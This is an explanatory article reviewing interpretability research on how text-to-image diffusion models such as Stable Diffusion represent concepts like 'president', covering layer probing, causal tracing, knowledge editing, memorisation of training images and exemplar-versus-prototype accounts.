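Common animals such as the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8 of 24, while uncommon ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly appeared only in the top layers. (Common animals had at least 1,500 Wikipedia page visits a day, and uncommon ones had fewer than 800.) DeepFloyd's pictures of uncommon animals first showed some animal, then the right general kind, and finally the species. In Stable Diffusion, the first meaningful picture already resembled the right animal, and later layers mostly refined it.

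For 30 celebrities prompted by name, a human figure appeared first and a recognisable face appeared only in the final layers. The prompts did not use roles, but the same pattern would predict that "the President of the United States" produces a generic person in early layers and a particular politician in late ones.

Toker and colleagues conclude that the encoder retrieves knowledge gradually instead of fetching it from one layer. However, the denoiser was trained on the encoder's final output, so it may be unable to use information in the form an early layer holds it. A face that first appears at layer 20 may therefore have been encoded earlier. Their main results also leave out prompts that failed at the last layer. Among simple prompts about coloured objects or one object in or on another, about 80 per cent of those that failed had produced a correct picture at some earlier layer, so the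 encoder can lose usable information. *Diffusion Lens* examines whole layers, and *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) points out that it does not separate the contributions of a layer's components.

### Corrupting a word and restoring one layer

Causal tracing tests components one at a time. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it from research on language models and applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The procedure has three runs:

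1. In the clean run, the model generates a picture from a prompt such as "a photo of an apple in a room", and the program saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the word embedding of "apple", and the apple disappears from the picture.
3. In the restored run, the embedding is still corrupted, but the program copies the saved activations of one layer back into the model.

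If the apple returns, that layer counts as causal. A layer's effect is how much it raises the CLIP score between the picture and the original prompt. If the score is 0.18 in the corrupted run, a layer that raises it to 0.28 has an effect of 0.10, while one that raises it to 0.19 has almost none. The researchers set the threshold for a causal layer with the help of people who judged whether restored pictures matched their prompts.

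The experiment used 1,344 prompts about objects, artistic styles, colours and actions. In the text encoder, only the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the relevant phrase ("States" in "the President of the United States") restored the content for all four. In the U-Net, many layers could restore content, but which ones did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer, for example, restored style but not objects, colours or actions. Convolutional blocks and self-attention layers often restored content on their own, while most cross-attention layers had little effect.

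Neither result establishes where the model stores the appearance of an apple. The first self-attention layer comes just after the corrupted embedding, so a clean copy of its output may simply pass on to later layers which word the prompt contained. The U-Net's saved activations come from a run in which the model was already drawing an apple, so copying them can bring in much of the apple itself. Basu and colleagues also replaced all the text vectors with noise in the cross-attention layers after the restored layer. Restoring a single convolutional block still brought the object back, which shows that those activations contain much of the picture.

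*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found the same single state in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in those of SDXL or DeepFloyd. Only about 5 per cent of the layers in SDXL's U-Net were causal, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strongly causal layer.

Their explanation is that a single causal state arises only when a model uses one CLIP text encoder by itself. DeepFloyd uses T5, in which each token's representation can include information from the words after it as well as before it, so information about a phrase doesn't have to collect at its last token. SDXL combines two CLIP encoders, and restoring a state in one might leave the other's output corrupted. The explanation fits the models they tested, but they tested only a few, and those models also differ in other ways.

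### Giving some layers a different prompt

The researchers developed another method, LocoGen, for the 2024 paper. It gives most cross-attention layers one prompt and a few adjacent layers another, then checks which prompt the picture follows. In one example, most layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 received "President of the United States" while a few received "Joe Biden". The layers that controlled who appeared in the picture started at layer 6.

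Three of SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers can be chosen in 54,740 ways, so LocoGen tests only sets of neighbouring layers, of which there are 68. It looks for the smallest set that works, and these sets contained between two and five layers. The following table gives the first layer of each set:

| Model | Facts, such as who is president | Objects | Artistic style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
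| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

In DeepFloyd, the location of the controlling layers depended on the prompt. They started at layer 12 for "The President of the United States" and at layer 6 for "The British Monarch". A model may associate each office with one person, so if it kept such facts in one place, we would expect the same layers to control both. Five evaluators looked at 132 pairs of pictures across the models and confirmed the intended change 92.58 per cent of the time.

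Cross-attention has little effect in causal tracing and a large effect in LocoGen, but these results are compatible because the methods test different things. Causal tracing tests whether one layer can restore the content when the others have lost the word, while LocoGen tests whether a few layers can change the content when the others still have the word. A layer could therefore be unable to restore the content alone and still be part of a group that can change it.

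LocoGen shows where information from the prompt takes effect, but the model may store the details of a face elsewhere. The controlling layers pass on vectors computed from "Joe Biden", and other parts of the U-Net may be mainly responsible for turning them into his features. Because the search covers only adjacent layers, it can miss other sets that would work equally well.

### Blocks of a diffusion transformer

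Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, ran a similar test on PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. They first ranked each model's blocks by how much the words in question contributed to the image. The contribution of text token $j$ to image token $i$ is

$$\text{cont}_{ij} = \Big\lVert \sum_h a^h_{ij}\, v^h_j\, W^h_o \Big\rVert$$

The layer's heads, indexed by $h$, are separate attention calculations that run in parallel. In each head, $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $v^h_j$ is the value vector from the text token, and $W^h_o$ is the matrix that converts the head's output into a contribution to the image token. A text token with a high attention weight can still contribute little if its converted value vector is short. With one head, a weight of 0.6 on a converted vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 on one of length 2 contributes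 0.4.

The researchers then gave the highest-ranked blocks a neutral prompt. For example, they replaced "the Batman walking through a desert" with "a character walking through a desert" and checked whether Batman disappeared from the image. The tests covered celebrities, landmarks, animals, artistic styles, copyrighted characters and sensitive content.

The results varied between models and between concepts. The important blocks were in a narrow part of SANA but were spread more widely in PixArt-α. In FLUX, withholding the specific prompt from a given number of blocks removed celebrities, places and copyrighted characters more effectively than animals. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to remove the style of about 80 per cent of the artists, but Van Gogh's style took about 12.

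The model's knowledge of "president" might be concentrated like its knowledge of a celebrity if it links the word to particular politicians, or spread out like its knowledge of an animal if it treats the word as a general role with many possible faces. The study has no category for social roles, but the same test would only require replacing "a president giving a speech" with a neutral prompt such as "a person giving a speech". Giving the neutral prompt to the same number of randomly chosen blocks would show how much the ranking of blocks matters.

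### What an attention map shows

The weights $a_{ij}$ also show which parts of the picture draw on which words. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, add up the cross-attention weights for each word in Stable Diffusion and enlarge the result into a heat map the size of the picture. For a prompt about a president holding a flag, the map for "flag" could show whether the word acts only on the flag or also on the president's lapel. They tested the maps for nouns by using them to outline the named objects, and asked people to rate the maps for other kinds of word. Descriptive adjectives acted on too much of the picture, so an adjective in the prompt may change more than the object it describes.

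According to *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023), these maps pool attention weights from different U-Net blocks, heads and denoising steps. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) reports that individual heads can respond to different visual concepts. Pooling can therefore hide a head that responds mainly to clothes or faces.

Researchers have extended this work to diffusion transformers. *ConceptAttention* (2025) describes these models' features as highly interpretable. Zarei and colleagues cite evidence that attention maps in models such as FLUX can accurately mark the relevant parts of a picture.

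Even a perfect attention map would not show how the model represents a president, because the layer calculates the weights from queries and keys, while the content each position receives comes from the values. Suppose a position has a weight of 0.6 on a word whose value vector is (1, 0). It receives (0.6, 0) from that word. If the value vector were (0, 1), the position would receive (0, 0.6), but the map would be the same.

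The editing method Prompt-to-Prompt uses this separation. It preserves a picture's layout through the attention maps while the text changes (*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, 2026), so the same map can be combined with different content.

A map for one word, such as "president", also leaves out any influence the word has on the picture through later tokens or the end marker.

### Changing who the president is

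Stable Diffusion 1.4 tends to draw Donald Trump when given the prompt "The President of the United States". *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) changes this to Joe Biden by editing one layer of the text encoder. The edit affects 0.24 per cent of the model's parameters and leaves the denoiser unchanged.

Each block of the encoder contains a small network, called an MLP, with two weight matrices. ReFACT treats the second matrix, $W$, as a memory that takes in a vector representing a phrase (the key, $k$) and returns information about it (the value, $v = Wk$). This is a hypothesis from research on language models, and these keys and values are different from those in attention. The edit takes three steps:

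1. The program runs several prompts that contain "The President of the United States" and averages the vectors that reach $W$ at the word "States". The average is the key, $k_*$.
2. It searches for a value, $v_*$, that makes the encoder's final vector for the phrase similar to the one for "Joe Biden", and different from those for "Donald Trump" and unrelated texts such as "a cat".
3. It changes $W$ so that the key now returns the new value.

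The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys in ordinary text and helps to protect other phrases. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

A small example shows why related phrases change too. Suppose that $W$ doubles every vector and that $C$ has no effect. The key for the phrase is (1, 0), so it returns (2, 0), which stands for Trump. We want (0, 2), for Biden. The edited matrix is

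$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

It now returns (0, 2) for the phrase. An unrelated phrase with the key (0, 1) still returns (0, 2). A related phrase with the key (0.6, 0.8) used to return (1.2, 1.6) and now returns (0, 2.8), a change 60 per cent as large as the change for the original phrase. The edit can therefore spread to paraphrases, but also to phrases that only happen to have similar keys.

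Arad and colleagues measured both effects on RoAD, a dataset of 100 edits to roles and to the appearance of objects, with 90 of them reserved for the final test. Efficacy is how often the edited phrase produces the new person or object. Generalisation is the same figure for related prompts. For an edit to "The Prince of Wales", these include "the Prince of Wales in the park" and "heir apparent to the British throne". Specificity is how often prompts that should be unaffected, such as "Prince Harry", keep their original content. All the figures are averages over 25 seeds:

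| Model and prompt | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, original prompt | 1.2% | 3.8% | 99.4% |
| Unedited, prompt names the new person or object | 98.1% | 96.7% | 99.4% |
| Edited with TIME | 52.2% | 42.7% | 75.4% |
| Edited with ReFACT | 93.4% | 86.8% | 95.4% |

TIME is an earlier method that edits the cross-attention layers. It was designed for small additions to a prompt, such as changing "roses" to "blue roses", and Arad and colleagues had to adapt it, so the comparison favours ReFACT. CLIP classified each picture by choosing between the old and new descriptions, so a picture that resembles neither Trump nor Biden could count as a success if it is slightly closer to Biden. The figures are averages over the whole dataset, not results for the presidency in particular.

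ReFACT reports edits to several offices other than the presidency. It changed the Prince of Wales from Charles to William, the Prime Minister of Japan from Shinzo Abe to Fumio Kishida, and the British monarch from Elizabeth to Charles. Another edit associated the Prime Minister of Canada with Beyoncé, and it still worked when the prompt abbreviated the title to "PM".

Basu and colleagues used their method DiffQuickFix, which edits the first self-attention layer of the text encoder, to update the American president and vice-president, the British monarch, the president of Brazil and England's Test cricket captain in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CLIP score for the outdated fact fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the correct one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Before the edits, the model drew Trump as the American president, Elizabeth as the British monarch and Jair Bolsonaro as the president of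 Brazil. For the vice-president it drew a mixture of American politicians, so it did not link every office to one person.

ReFACT's most informative result about what "president" means to the model is that the edit from Trump to Biden left the pictures for "a president" and "the president" mostly unchanged. This makes sense if the edit depends on the key at "States", since neither prompt contains that word. The few seeds that had produced Trump before the edit now produced a generic president who looked like neither man. The model evidently connects the specific office with the general word, but changing the person attached to the office does not simply attach the new person to the word.

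### Whether a successful edit shows where the concept is stored

Even if changing one layer changes the president, ReFACT's results are a good reason not to conclude that the layer contained the fact. Before choosing a layer, Arad and colleagues tried the edit at 11 layers of the text encoder, using ten examples from RoAD. Efficacy was 100 per cent at ten of the layers and 99.6 per cent at the other. Generalisation and specificity were best overall at layer 7, but even the worst layer scored 0.878 on a combined measure, against 0.955 for the best.

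By contrast, DiffQuickFix worked only at the first of the 12 self-attention layers in the same version of Stable Diffusion. A successful edit at a layer therefore doesn't show that the fact is stored there, since by that test DiffQuickFix would place it in the first layer and the other method in almost any layer.

The difference probably comes from how the edits work. ReFACT searches for a value at the chosen layer that makes the final output resemble "Joe Biden", and it has a good chance of finding one as long as information from that layer reaches the output. DiffQuickFix calculates what the layer would have produced for the replacement words. At a later layer, that output may be too weak to overcome what earlier layers have already passed on about the original phrase. The two methods also edit different matrices.

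A successful edit shows that the layer can influence which person appears. It is weaker evidence that the original model used the layer to make that choice, and weaker still that the layer contains the person's appearance. ReFACT leaves the denoiser unchanged, and the prompt "Donald Trump" is still supposed to produce Trump after the edit. Most of the model's information about both men's faces must therefore have existed before the edit and remain after it, while the edit changes which man the phrase produces.

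A preliminary experiment with people the model had never seen supports this interpretation, because it used one method to supply a person's appearance and another to connect it to the office. ReFACT alone can't assign the presidency to somebody unknown to the model. Arad and colleagues therefore first used DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new person from a few photographs, and then used ReFACT to edit the phrase to refer to that person.

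The text encoder may still contribute some details of appearance. When Arad and colleagues used ReFACT to change one facial feature, for example by adding glasses to a celebrity, the whole face sometimes changed. TIME, which edits cross-attention, preserved the face better. In another experiment, editing the text encoder's lower layers changed facial expressions more than editing its higher layers did, whereas most other edits worked better in the higher layers. Different parts of a person's description may therefore depend on different layers.

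Redundancy also makes it hard to say where a concept is located. Transformers usually have more parameters than they need, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that they can represent the same information in many components, depending on the input. Suppose two layers each provide enough information to draw Biden. Restoring either one would bring him back, so causal tracing would identify both. Removing the information from only one might change nothing, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the layer was irrelevant.

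A better test would combine these interventions on the same prompt. For "a president", a researcher could remove the relevant information from one candidate layer, then from several together, and compare each result with an equally large change elsewhere. If only one layer were needed to produce the president, and restoring that layer alone brought the president back, that would be much stronger evidence for a single location than one successful edit.

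Concepts that researchers have "erased" from a model often turn out to still be present, which implies that an edit can block the usual connection between a prompt and a representation without removing the representation.

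## Known individuals, averages and merged meanings

Edits to Stable Diffusion show that it can draw particular presidents and connect them with an office, but not what it relies on when the prompt is just "a president". It could rely on individual people it has learned, or on a typical president who resembles nobody in particular. Psychologists have debated the same two possibilities for human concepts.

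### Exemplars and prototypes

Psychologists first thought that people learn definitions of categories. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and others showed that natural categories lack defining features and that their members share only a family resemblance. *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models* describes two theories that followed. In prototype theory, people compare a new case with an abstract average of the category. In exemplar theory, they compare it with the members they know, without needing an average.

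Exemplar theory predicts that pictures of "a president" will each resemble one identifiable president or a mix of several. It also predicts that training the model without photographs of Obama would eliminate the pictures that resemble him and leave the others much the same. Prototype theory predicts that the pictures will vary around one typical president, and that leaving out Obama would shift all of them slightly.

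The two theories are hard to tell apart in people. *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* fitted both models to the choices of 71 participants. The prototype model fitted 41 of them best, the exemplar model fitted 14 best, and neither model fitted most of the rest. The entry *Concepts* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science concludes that both theories may well be needed. *Relating categorization to set summary statistics perception* raises a third possibility, that a prototype may be a secondary readout of many blurry exemplars, in which case people would have an average available without having stored one.

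### How one denoiser can produce both

This third possibility has a precise form in diffusion models. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) shows that an ideal denoiser predicts the average of all its training images when the noise is very strong, and the single nearest one when it is very weak. A prompt restricts both predictions to the training images that fit it.

Suppose a picture were one number, the president's age, and the training set had two presidents, aged 45 and 75. Given a noisy value of 50, the ideal denoiser predicts 59.4, close to the average, if the noise has a standard deviation of 60 years. If the standard deviation is 5 years, it predicts 45.0. The denoiser has stored only the two presidents, but it behaves as if it had a prototype when the noise is high, as it is early in generation. A typical-looking president at that stage is therefore poor evidence that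 the model has a separate representation of the average.

An ideal denoiser would always end with one of the two men. To study why real models do not, Kaiser and Kollmann add an error of size $\delta$ to a toy model:

$$y_\delta(x,\sigma) = \frac{\delta^2 x + \sigma^2\, y^*(x,\tilde\sigma)}{\tilde\sigma^2}, \qquad \tilde\sigma^2 = \sigma^2 + \delta^2$$

Here $x$ is the noisy value, $\sigma$ is the noise strength, and $y^*$ is the ideal prediction. Late in generation, $\sigma$ is small and the formula mostly returns $x$. For example, if $x = 58$ and $\sigma = 2$, the ideal denoiser predicts 45.0, but one with an error of 10 years predicts 57.9, so the president stays somewhere between the two men.

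The toy model shows how a model could produce people it has never seen without any concept of a typical president. But its training data are points on a circle, and its errors are random in every direction. Random errors in a photograph would spoil the picture of a known person rather than produce a good picture of a new one, so a real model's errors must be much more orderly.

### Known people or the nearest words

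The best evidence for exemplars is still the list of American presidents that Conceptor returned for "president". Stable Diffusion may blend these men's features, or their names may be the nearest available words for a face that matches no real person. Conceptor returns only single tokens, so it can return "Obama" but not "grey-haired politician of about sixty".

Other lists by Chefer and colleagues suggest that the right interpretation depends on the concept. For "basketball player", the leading words were Kobe, LeBron, Shaq, Bryant, Jordan, Donovan and Kyrie, most of which clearly refer to real players. For "movie star", they were Aubrey, Bourne, Lucille, Gloria, Marilyn, Monroe and Oswald. This list clearly includes Marilyn Monroe, but Bourne is better known as a film character, and "Gloria" might contribute only a generic woman's face. The list for "president" looks more like the one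 for "basketball player".

Chefer and colleagues propose that diffusion models can memorise by mixing inputs as well as by reproducing them one at a time. As an example, they removed "Trump" from Conceptor's mixture, and the remaining face resembled Obama's. This does not test what the model does with the ordinary prompt.

A researcher could use a face-recognition network to compare several hundred generated presidents with photographs of Obama, Trump and the others, and with photographs of obscure politicians matched for age, sex, skin colour and hair. If the names are only the nearest words, the generated faces should be no closer to the famous men than to their obscure counterparts. Blending would make a single generated face unusually close to two or more famous men. It would also be useful to run Conceptor on photographs of small-town mayors, because the names would be much weaker evidence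 if it returned Obama and Biden for them too.

Arad and colleagues found a few seeds for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced images of Trump from the prompt "a president". The model can evidently draw a specific known person for this prompt, but these cases don't show what it does for most seeds.

### Copying photographs

Besides drawing new pictures of a known man, diffusion models sometimes copy a photograph of him. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) gave the first large demonstration of such copying in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data, 175 million pictures in total. Then they looked for captions where at least 10 of the 500 pictures were nearly identical. Near-identical pictures from different random seeds suggest that the model is reproducing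 a particular image.

They compared the suspected copies with the training images by a pixel distance:

$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, each between 0 and 1. If every value differs by 0.1, the distance is 0.1. With 0.15 as the limit, Nasr and colleagues found 94 copies, and a check by eye brought the total to 109. More than half showed a recognisable person. Most of the copied images had appeared at least 100 times in the training data, though the search had concentrated on duplicates. Imagen, a larger model from Google, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 images they tried.

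Their example of an image that does not count as copying is more relevant to "president". Given the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama", Stable Diffusion produced a recognisable Obama, but the nearest training images were more than 0.3 away. An exemplar in an image generator can therefore be a person the model has learned from many photographs, rather than any one of those photographs.

Pixel distance misses some copies, however. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found "template verbatims", in which the model reproduces most of a training image but changes part of it. For example, it might copy the lectern and pose from a press photograph of a president but change the tie. Webster extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4, and template verbatims persisted even in systems whose developers had removed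 duplicates from the training data. Exact copies are much rarer in such systems. For this reason, *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) studies both kinds of copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only template verbatims in version 2.0.

The pictures from "a president" vary across seeds, so the first stage of the search by Nasr and colleagues would not flag them as possible copies. Each could still be a copy of a different photograph, and the only way to rule this out is to compare each picture with the training data.

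### When copying begins

*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) later explained why large models copy so little. The team trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training face was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

The models produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs they were trained on. They began to copy those photographs later, after roughly 300 steps per photograph, which would be about 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and about 3 million for 10,000. Between 100,000 steps and the start of copying, a model makes good new faces, but it would start to copy if training continued. The delay was still proportional to the number of photographs when every training step used all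 of them, so it does not come merely from using each photograph less often.

These are small models without prompts, but there is some evidence from larger ones. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that several models, including Stable Diffusion, also produce new images first and copies later. In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) study model size instead of training time. On synthetic and image-like data, they could predict how large a model has to be before memorisation takes over.

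In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) consider it largely settled that large diffusion models avoid memorising because training stops long before they would start. They argue that researchers should now ask what the models learn before that point. This question is more useful for "president" because a model that has not begun to copy could still have learned a few individual men, a typical face, or separate features.

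Common measures of image quality, such as FID, do not show whether a model has gone beyond its training photographs. Marion and Wu trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and used FID to measure how far the generated pictures as a set were from the training pictures and from unseen ones. The two distances stayed almost the same even as the models went from producing new pictures to producing copies.

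The average training image may also be a poor guide to presidents. A famous official portrait can appear hundreds of times in the training data with slightly different captions, and Nasr and colleagues extracted duplicates most often. A model could learn that portrait very well even if its training ended far too early for it to copy most photographs of politicians.

Between copying and full independence there is a middle state. Kaiser and Kollmann took predictions that diffusion models made partway through generation and compared them with training images and with unseen images of the same class. Their measure is

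$$B = S_{\text{train}} - S_{\text{unseen}}$$

where each $S$ is the average cosine similarity to the 20 nearest images of that kind. In models trained on CIFAR and ImageNet, $B$ grew with longer training and larger size, while the similarity to unseen images did not fall. The pictures were leaning towards the training data without having to copy any of it.

The same comparison would show whether Stable Diffusion has learned Obama's face or has partly learned its training photographs of him. In the second case, its pictures of presidents would be closer to those photographs than to unseen ones. The toy model also predicts a stronger lean toward training photographs when the condition is narrower or the guidance is stronger. "A president" covers far fewer photographs than "a person", so pictures generated from it may depend more on particular photographs.

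### Making an average picture

Researchers have also tried to produce the prototype directly. Averaging the pixels of a thousand presidents gives a blur, because their faces and lecterns are in different places. Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues average inside the model instead, in h-space. Their method is called Diffusion Mental Averages (DMA), and most of their tests use Realistic Vision v5.1:

1. The program draws 1,000 grids of random noise.
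2. At the current denoising step, it runs the U-Net on all 1,000 latents with the same prompt and calculates the average of their middle-layer activations.
3. It adjusts each latent 300 times so that its own activation moves closer to that average. The model's weights do not change.
4. It denoises every adjusted latent by one step, and then calculates a new average from the results.
5. After doing this for the first 10 of 20 steps, it completes the images in the ordinary way.

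With $H$ as the middle-layer activation and $K$ as the number of latents, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\bar A_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(z_k), \qquad \min_{z_i}\,\lVert H(z_i) - \bar A_t\rVert^2$$

The latents converge first on the head's position and then on its appearance. By the end they produce almost the same picture, so any of them can serve as the average.

Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues tested 12 concepts, but not "president". They used three animals, three objects, three abstract ideas and three kinds of person (astronaut, doctor and firefighter). The comparison methods, D⁴M and MGD³, come from research on compressing datasets into a few examples. D⁴M averages the finished latents, adds noise to the average and denoises it again, while MGD³ steers the generation of a new image towards that average. Consistency is the average CLIP distance between ten results from the same 1,000 noise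 grids. Representativeness is the average CLIP distance from a result to 1,000 ordinary samples. ImageReward predicts how much people would like the picture.

| Method | Consistency (lower is better) | Representativeness (lower is better) | ImageReward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMA | 0.031 | 0.179 | 1.002 |
| D⁴M | 0.168 | 0.197 | 0.823 |
| MGD³ | 0.180 | 0.195 | 0.755 |
| Plain average of latents | 0 | 0.473 | −2.262 |

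The plain average in the last row is perfectly consistent but badly blurred, so consistency alone is a poor measure of quality. DMA has a small lead in representativeness. For the three kinds of person, which are closest to "president", MGD³ scored marginally better on this measure, at 0.140 against DMA's 0.142, although DMA led on two other measures of visual distance.

### What a sharp average proves

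The procedure forces the latents toward the same activation. If three latents had activations of 1, 2 and 9, the program would pull all three to 4, which is not near any of the original values, and the measured consistency would then be excellent. Ten results from one set of noise grids resemble each other because the program has adjusted each latent 3,000 times to make them similar.

A fairer test is whether separate sets of noise produce the same picture. The supplement by Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues compares four such sets. The four averages differed noticeably with 100 latents in each set, but looked much alike with 1,000. However, averages of large samples are stable whether or not the model stores anything at the centre. The average height of a thousand adults is also stable, even if few of them are exactly that tall.

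Two failed variants suggest that the model does not contain a finished average picture. In one, the program inserted the average activation directly instead of adjusting the noise. The images remained inconsistent because the skip connections still carried each latent's own information. In the other, the program used averages calculated in advance from 1,000 ordinary runs as targets, which led to artefacts that got worse in later steps. The sharp picture appears only when the program recalculates the average from latents that it has already pushed together.

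The denoiser turns the aligned latents into a sharp, plausible picture without new weights, so the average must lie in a region that the model can handle well. This does not show that the model uses the average when it draws an ordinary president.

Not all of the averages look like prototypes. For "freedom", DMA consistently produced the Statue of Liberty, a very clear exemplar. For "Italy", several variants of Stable Diffusion gave a scene like a canal in Venice. If most samples of a concept show the same famous thing, their average shows it too, so an average president who looked like Obama would be consistent with either theory.

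"Fan" is an even stronger reason for caution. Its single average was an electric fan, with no trace of the word's less common meanings. The method produced a sharp picture even though the word has no single typical instance, so a sharp picture doesn't show that a word has one. Guidance also affects the result, as does a long negative prompt that steered the model away from drawings, close-ups and badly formed hands.

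### Words with several meanings

A word with unrelated meanings makes it easier to see how a model combines alternatives. Given the prompt "a bat", a generator could draw the animal with some random seeds and the wooden club with others. It could also show both in one picture, with the animal flying over a baseball player, or fuse them into one object, such as a club with wings.

Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg reported in 2022 that DALL·E 2 sometimes drew two meanings of one word in the same picture. That year, White and Cotterell proposed, based on Stable Diffusion, that CLIP's text encoder gives such a word a vector that combines its meanings, and that the denoiser can then draw more than one of them. A combined vector does not determine which of the three patterns will appear. The text vectors for a prompt are the same for every seed, so if a model given "bat" draws only animals from some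 seeds and only clubs from others, the starting noise must determine which meaning the denoiser draws.

Chefer and colleagues found two of these patterns in Stable Diffusion. "Big apple" produced an apple and New York City as separate things in one picture. "Crane" produced a single object that appeared to be a machine, but its structure changed when they reduced the weight of "stork" in Conceptor's mixture for "crane". They concluded that the object took its appearance from the machine and its shape from the bird, although someone looking only at the finished picture would see just a machine.

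This result is suggestive, but the test, like the one with "Trump", changed only Conceptor's made-up word and had no control with other words of equal weight.

Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues treat "crane" as a choice between two meanings, the bird and the machine, and try to give each its own average. They generate ordinary samples, group them by their CLIP embeddings, and apply DMA to the noise behind each group. They avoided grouping by h-space activations, which vary randomly and change from step to step, because this made them unreliable for separating meanings. This is surprising, since simple shifts in h-space can control a smile. However, adding a smile changes a picture far less than replacing a bird with a machine, and the skip connections may carry much of that larger difference.

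The groups from CLIP did not fit the diffusion model well either. Averages within a group often failed to show its meaning until the researchers trained a small adapter or a new word vector for each group. They acknowledge that an adapter changes the model under study, although it learns only from the model's own pictures. The separate averages therefore show that the samples fall into groups CLIP can recognise, but not that the diffusion model keeps the meanings apart in the same way.

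Both studies tested these words on U-Nets from the Stable Diffusion family. A newer model with a stronger text encoder might depict only one meaning more reliably, especially if the rest of the prompt makes the meaning clear. To compare models, a researcher could score each picture of "a crane" for the bird and for the machine, and note which region produced each score. A picture of only one meaning would have one high score, a picture showing both separately would have two high scores from different regions, and a picture that fused them would have both scores come from the same region.

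### The mixture that fits "president"

Stable Diffusion could combine the presidents it knows in the same three ways as the meanings of "crane". It might draw Trump from one seed and Obama from another, put both in one picture, or merge them into one face. The evidence so far fits a mixture of choosing one president and merging several. A few seeds in version 1.4 gave a recognisable Trump, while the single example from Chefer and colleagues looks like two men merged into one. For "The President of the United States", version 1.4 usually drew Trump, so that phrase is closer to a single exemplar.

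Nearly all the exemplars share the suit, the flag and the lectern, so a model that blended known men would draw these things just as a model with a prototype would. They therefore give the prototype account little independent support, and DMA adds little more. The simplest description is that Stable Diffusion draws "a president" from a neighbourhood of particular American politicians, and that averaging its samples can produce a typical president. However, there is little evidence that the model blends these politicians.

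A controlled training experiment would distinguish between the accounts. A researcher could invent 20 people, none of whom looks like the average of the group, render many pictures of each, and train a small text-to-image model on them with the caption "a president". A model that reproduces single exemplars would draw faces close to the 20, a model that blends exemplars would draw faces that combine features of two or three of them, and a model with a prototype would mostly draw faces near the average, which were absent from the training data.

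The researcher would then remove one person and train the model again. Suppose this person is 80 and the other 19 have an average age of 60, so the average falls from 61 to 60. If the model uses each exemplar equally often, the only change is that the pictures of the 80-year-old, about one in 20, disappear. If it has a prototype, the whole set of faces becomes about a year younger. The average age of the generated presidents falls by one year in both cases, so the researcher would have to compare the full spread of faces.
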